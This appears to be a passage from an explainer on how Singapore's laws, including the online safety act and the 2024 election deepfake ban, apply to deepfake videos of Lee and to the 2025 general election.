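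The June 2024 videos were a better case for a correction. There were only two, and they used the face and voice of a real minister on subjects he often discussed, so viewers had less reason to find them absurd. The ministry's other two reasons against a correction did apply, since Lee had issued a public warning that the press reported widely and TikTok had removed the videos. Ministers have not explained why they issued no correction in 2024, but their reasoning was quite possibly the same.

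### The Online Safety Commission

Parliament has since passed the Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act 2025, or OSRAA, which created an Online Safety Commission where victims can report 13 kinds of online harm. If the commissioner has reason to suspect that a harm has occurred, they can order the poster, the administrator of a page or the platform to stop it. Ignoring the order is a crime.

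One of the 13 harms is deepfake abuse, which appears as "inauthentic material abuse" in section 16 of the Parliament of Singapore's *Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Bill* (2025). The definition, given in LawPlayer's *Section 16 — Inauthentic material abuse*, covers fake material about someone that a reasonable observer would expect to harass, alarm, distress or humiliate them because it is false or misleading. An illustration in the act excludes a fake that its poster has prominently marked as AI-generated.

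Lee could probably qualify as a victim. The commission will help citizens, permanent residents and people with certain other ties to Singapore, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Victims of online harms will be able to get quick redress*, and section 16 refers to "a person", with no exception for ministers. Showing the right kind of harm would be harder. Lee complained that the June 2024 videos endangered the national interest, which is not part of the section 16 test. He would have to argue that they were likely to distress or humiliate him personally. That might work for the clip in which he appears to call the Philippine president unintelligent, but the argument would be weaker for the one in which he seems to lecture calmly on American reliability.

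The question is theoretical for now, because the commission opened on 29 June 2026 covering only five harms: online harassment, doxxing (publishing someone's private details), stalking, intimate image abuse and image-based child abuse. The Ministry of Law's *The Online Safety Commission Begins Operations on 29 June 2026* (2026) states that the other eight will follow "progressively" but gives no dates. A mid-2026 explainer in The Straits Times includes deepfake abuse among those eight, and there is no public sign that the commission has started covering it.

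Under OSRAA, the commissioner can require a platform to hand over a user's name or contact details, and the victim can apply for them in order to sue, according to the Ministry of Law's *Online Safety Commission and Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act 2025* (2026). This would have been valuable in 2024, but victims must apply within 12 months of the harm or of learning about it, whichever is later. Lee knew about the videos by 27 June 2024, so his 12 months would have ended before Parliament passed the act.

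### The promised code of practice

In 2024 the government also promised a code of practice that would make social media services do more about digitally manipulated content, and aimed to introduce it in 2025. The code could require platforms to have systems ready in advance, whereas most of the powers described above depend on an official noticing a particular video or a victim reporting one.

The code does not seem to have appeared. The POFMA Office's *Codes of Practice* lists three codes, on credible sources, political advertisements and the abuse of online accounts. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *New Code of Practice for Online Safety for App Distribution Services* (2025) describes a code that IMDA introduced in March 2025, but it applies to app stores and concerns content such as sexual and violent material. In June 2026, the Ministry of Law summarised IMDA's work of the previous two years and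 mentioned the app-store code and a set of assessment reports on social media services, but nothing on manipulated content.

The police issued three more codes on 17 August 2026, including one for social media. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *SPF Issues New and Enhanced Codes of Practice*, the codes require platforms to disrupt scams and malicious cyber activity. They may well cover a future deepfake of Lee recommending an investment, but one of him discussing the Philippines would fall outside that purpose.

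## What does the election deepfake law ban, and would it have covered these videos?

The Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Act 2024, or ELIONA, bans realistic fakes of candidates, but only during an election period. It could not have applied to the June 2024 videos, because Singapore had no election under way and Parliament had not yet passed the act. If the same videos had appeared during the 2025 general election campaign, the ban would have covered them only if a clip about US-China relations counts as election advertising.

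### How the law came about

Before the June 2024 videos appeared, opposition MP He Ting Ru had asked what candidates could do about a deepfake released on Polling Day or the day before it, Cooling-off Day, when campaigning must stop. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *Recourse for political candidates affected by deepfake or fake news* (2024), a written reply of 8 May, the Returning Officer, who runs the election, could order the removal of any election advertising that went online on those two days. That power did not cover deepfakes released earlier in the campaign.

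On 9 July, twelve days after Lee's warning, the minister for digital development and information, Josephine Teo, discussed a temporary ban on deepfakes at a public talk. South Korea bans them for the 90 days before an election, but she said this would not work in Singapore, where nobody knows the polling date that far ahead (Singapore Law Watch, *Temporary deepfake ban discussed as way to tackle AI falsehoods*). The government introduced its election deepfake bill on 9 September. Parliament passed it on 15 October (Chin, 2024, *Bill passed to counter digitally manipulated content, deepfakes during elections*), and the law took effect on 22 January 2025.

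Given the timing, the June 2024 videos of Lee may have added to the pressure for a law, but nothing Teo told Parliament shows that they did. The newspaper report on her July talk mentioned them as a recent example of deepfakes of politicians. When she presented the bill, she relied on foreign elections and investment scams (Teo, 2024, *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Second Reading*). She described robocalls in which a fake Joe Biden discouraged Democrats from voting in the New Hampshire primary, and a fake recording of a Slovak politician discussing vote-rigging, which spread just before that country's pre-election silence period. She also played MPs a deepfake of herself that one person had made in an hour.

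POFMA already let ministers act against false statements, but MDDI's *New Legal Measures to Uphold Integrity of Online Advertising During Elections* argued that the government still needed "targeted levers" for fakes of candidates. After the election, Teo (2025) gave two reasons in *Remarks By Minister Josephine Teo at the Singapore Press Club Awards 2025*: POFMA usually leaves the falsehood online beside a correction, and the correction does not reach everyone who saw the falsehood. A short campaign leaves little time to fix either problem.

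### The four conditions

The ban covers only content that meets all four of these conditions:

1. It is or includes online election advertising.
2. Someone has generated or manipulated it digitally.
3. It shows a candidate saying or doing something that the candidate did not say or do.
4. It is realistic enough that some members of the public would reasonably believe it.

Online election advertising means any online material that people can reasonably regard as intended to help or hurt a candidate's or party's electoral prospects, so an ordinary user's unpaid post can qualify.

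The second and third conditions go beyond AI to cover Photoshop, dubbing and splicing. In one illustration in the Parliament of Singapore's *Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Bill* (2024), the candidate really said every word, but the video was edited to add a long pause between two sentences.

Teo said that to judge realism, officials would look at how closely a fake matches the candidate's features and mannerisms, and whether it uses real people and places, as in a fake rally speech set at a familiar rally site. The fake need only convince some people. She pointed out that many MPs would find it unbelievable that the prime minister would give investment advice on social media, yet they had all met residents who had fallen for such scams.

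Labelling content as AI-made does not exempt it from the ban. Teo (2024) explained in *Closing Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Second Reading* that viewers may miss a label, and anyone who recirculates the content can remove the label. The ban also covers fakes that flatter the candidate. It exempts private messages and news from authorised news agencies, but a WhatsApp or Telegram group that anyone can join does not count as private.

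South Korea's ban lasts longer and, as Teo described it, is broader. It covers all campaign videos that use AI-generated content, and offenders face up to seven years in jail or a fine of up to 50 million won (almost S$50,000). South Korea's election commission had taken down 388 deepfakes by the time she spoke. Singapore's government considered banning all political deepfakes during elections but decided this was unnecessary, because a party that uses AI to improve a poster's background does not mislead anyone about what a candidate said.

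### From complaint to takedown

The candidate depicted normally starts the process. According to *Modes of Campaigning*, a guide from Singapore's Elections Department (ELD), candidates can report a fake to the Returning Officer with a declaration that it falsely depicts their words or actions. Members of the public and rival candidates can also report fakes, but officials will still ask the person depicted for a declaration. The Returning Officer can act without one in exceptional cases, such as when the facts are widely known.

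Officials then check whether the content is manipulated. They have commercial and in-house tools, including AlchemiX, which compares a suspect recording with the speaker's real voice. Teo declined to describe the tools fully, to keep deepfake makers from learning how to get around them. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often the tools make mistakes.

If the complaint is valid, the Returning Officer issues a corrective direction (distinct from POFMA's correction direction), which can require the poster to remove the content or the platform to block it in Singapore. Teo expected recipients to respond within hours, and said the government would tell the public about each direction.

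A social media company that disobeys a direction without a reasonable excuse faces a fine of up to S$1 million. Anyone else who does so faces a fine of up to S$1,000, up to 12 months in jail, or both. Publishing or sharing a banned fake is a crime with the same maximum of S$1,000 and 12 months, even if the Returning Officer never issues a direction. People who share one have a defence if they can prove they did not know, and had no reason to believe, that it was false.

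Someone who thinks the Returning Officer wrongly removed their content can send evidence and, if that fails, ask a court for judicial review. A candidate who knowingly makes a false declaration can be fined up to S$2,000 and barred from standing for election, and can lose the seat if they won.

### Applying the law to the videos of Lee

Even if the act had been in force in June 2024, it would not have applied to the videos. No writ of election, the formal order that starts the election period, had been issued, and Lee was an MP but not a candidate. A ban lasting 90 days before polling day, as in South Korea, or 120 days, as in a Californian law that Teo also cited, would not have covered them either, because the first video went up more than ten months before polling day on 3 May 2025.

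If someone had instead posted the rally video during the 2025 campaign, when Lee was a candidate, whether the ban covered it would have depended partly on the date. Bernama, the Malaysian news agency, reported on Nomination Day that he was leading the ruling party's team in Ang Mo Kio, and ELD's *Candidates Elected as Members of Parliament* lists him among the winners there. Between the issue of the writ on 15 April and the close of nominations on 23 April, the ban would have covered fakes of Lee only if he had paid his election deposit and agreed to appear on a public list of prospective candidates. After nominations closed, it would have covered them automatically until polling closed.

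The video was probably the one the Taiwan FactCheck Center examined, which had a cloned voice and an invented script. If so, it would easily have met the second and third conditions. It would not have mattered that the footage came from 2019, because the ban covers things a candidate seems to have said at "some other time". Whether it met the realism condition is slightly less clear, because the lip-sync was poor in places and Teo said she would expect a realistic fake to have few such flaws. But some viewers would probably have believed it, since the footage showed a real speech and Lee often spoke about foreign affairs.

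Whether the video was election advertising is much less clear. Teo told Parliament that content need not mention a candidate's constituency, and that officials would make a "holistic assessment" of whether it could unduly influence voters. A fake in which a leading figure of the ruling party takes Beijing's side might well influence some voters. But the legal definition depends on what the material seems intended to do, so an effect on votes would not be enough. Neither of the June 2024 videos is reported to have mentioned a Singapore party or election. The Chinese account that was probably the first to post the rally video did so when no election was near.

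The ban also covers reposts, so anyone who reposted the clip in April 2025 could have turned it into election advertising. A caption urging Ang Mo Kio voters to reject a pro-China Lee would almost certainly have made it so. An upload with no caption, from an account that also posts festival greetings, probably would not have counted as election advertising. The authority that exercises POFMA powers in place of ministers during an election could still have acted against that upload.

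Even a successful complaint under ELIONA would have dealt with only part of Lee's concern, because a corrective direction to a platform blocks a video only in Singapore, as a POFMA order does.

### Objections to the law

Yip Hon Weng and He Ting Ru wanted the ban to last longer. Teo shared their concern but said the government could not start a ban a set number of days before polling day, because the date is not known until the writ announces it. For deepfakes outside the election period, she pointed to the promised code of practice, which still does not seem to have appeared. Her objection applies to a ban timed from polling day, like South Korea's, but not to a permanent ban on realistic fakes of politicians. ELIONA did not apply to the YouTube campaign against Wong because it fell outside any general election period.

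Two other MPs, Zhulkarnain Abdul Rahim and Vikram Nair, asked why the law did not cover fakes of people who are not candidates, such as a fake of a celebrity endorsing a candidate. Teo replied that the government would have to decide how influential someone must be to qualify, and that an unknown person can become prominent during a campaign. This is a real difficulty, but the law also left out some people who were obviously influential. Before the 2025 election, the former president Halimah Yacob complained to the police about an anti-government deepfake of her, according to the South China Morning Post's *Singapore ex-president Halimah Yacob files police report over anti-government deepfake video*. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, treated that video as a breach of the 2024 rules. That appears to be a mistake, since Halimah was not a candidate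 and the election period had not begun. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a survey of misinformation laws, mentions a synthetic video of Lee Kuan Yew, Lee's late father and Singapore's first prime minister, which circulated before the same election. Many voters still revere him, but he could not be a candidate either.

He also opposed the exemption for news. Teo said this puzzled her, because He had called for short videos to educate the public, and those would have to show fakes too. She said authorised news agencies have a duty to report fairly and already reproduce images from scams as a warning. The exemption does not cover ordinary people. A voter who reposts a fake to expose it cannot claim to have believed it, and adding the words "this is fake" does not automatically make the post legal. Lee's advice not to share such videos even as a warning therefore also makes legal sense during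 an election.

Teo said that memes and caricatures were safe as long as they did not mislead anyone about what a candidate had said or done. A cartoon or a picture of a minister in a superhero costume would therefore be allowed. A convincing parody in a candidate's voice is riskier, because the legal test is whether some people would reasonably believe it, and Teo's example of the investment scams shows that some people are easily deceived.

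Hany Soh raised the "liar's dividend", the advantage dishonest people gain when they can dismiss a genuine recording as a deepfake. Teo answered that officials would not rely on the candidate's word alone and that a liar could lose the seat. Those are serious deterrents, but a campaign lasts only a few weeks, and a court would probably convict a lying candidate after the vote. If the technical check also failed, people could vote without access to a genuine recording that might have changed their minds.

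Press coverage of the planned ban raised the question of free speech. The act leaves people free to criticise candidates in their own words, and it bans flattering fakes as well as hostile ones. But people can be jailed for fakes that some viewers might believe, and before any court is involved, a government official decides whether content must be removed. The risk of political bias is hard to judge because the 2025 election produced no record of contested decisions.

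### The May 2025 election

CNA found 73 election-related AI videos on TikTok from the first days of the campaign, 15 to 19 April, about seven times the daily rate of the previous month. According to The Week's *Surge in AI-generated political videos ahead of Singapore general elections* (2025), 11 of the 73 contained generated or manipulated images of prospective candidates and might therefore have broken the new law. Wong appeared in seven of the 11. Lee appeared in some of the 73, but it is unclear from the report whether those were among the 11.

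Even the 11 videos were only possible breaches. The most viewed, with more than 70,000 plays, combined an AI portrait of Wong with a computer-generated Thai voiceover and a caption about the dissolution of Parliament, which had really happened. Other videos showed politicians in football kit or imperial robes, which few viewers would have taken for real footage.

There is no public record of a corrective direction against a deepfake during the campaign. The ministry had said it would notify the public of any problems, but the list of press releases from ELD (2025) includes only one takedown notice up to late June, and it concerned posts by foreigners. So there were probably no deepfake directions, though no official seems to have said so outright.

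The one takedown notice did rely on ELIONA, but on a less noticed part of the act, which allowed corrective directions against election advertising by foreigners. On 25 April, the home affairs ministry and ELD announced that Meta had received such directions over three Facebook posts (MHA, 2025). Two were by Malaysian politicians, and the third was by an Australian who had given up Singapore citizenship. He had accused several Malay-Muslim MPs of failing their community and said it did not need another MP like them. The government therefore counts a post as election advertising even if it only criticises sitting MPs. But that post was still about who should be in Parliament, and a clip about American reliability is much less connected to an election.

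Fake accounts were a larger documented problem than deepfakes. International IDEA reported that more than 900 fake accounts had posted over 5,000 coordinated comments on Facebook by 29 April. ELIONA's deepfake ban does not cover written comments that depict no candidate. MDDI (2025) told Parliament that it had made no removal requests over inauthentic accounts but had worked with Meta, which acted against them under its own rules.

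In July 2025 Teo said that Singapore had not seen a surge in malicious synthetic content and that people had mostly used AI for memes, parodies and light-hearted voiceovers. This is broadly consistent with a survey of 2,071 voters just after the election, in which 64.3 per cent said they had rarely or never come across AI-manipulated content (Soon, Pang and Quek, 2026, *Media and Internet Use During General Election 2025*).

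The survey suggested that there might have been little abuse, that ELIONA might have deterred it, or that voters might have failed to recognise it. The last possibility is serious because just over half of the respondents were confident that they could spot AI-manipulated content, while Teo cited a government survey in which only one person in four could tell deepfakes from real videos. The evidence for deterrence is thin because nobody can count the illegal videos that people decided not to make. AI videos increased sharply after 15 April, so the ban did not put people off making them in general, but most of those videos were probably legal.
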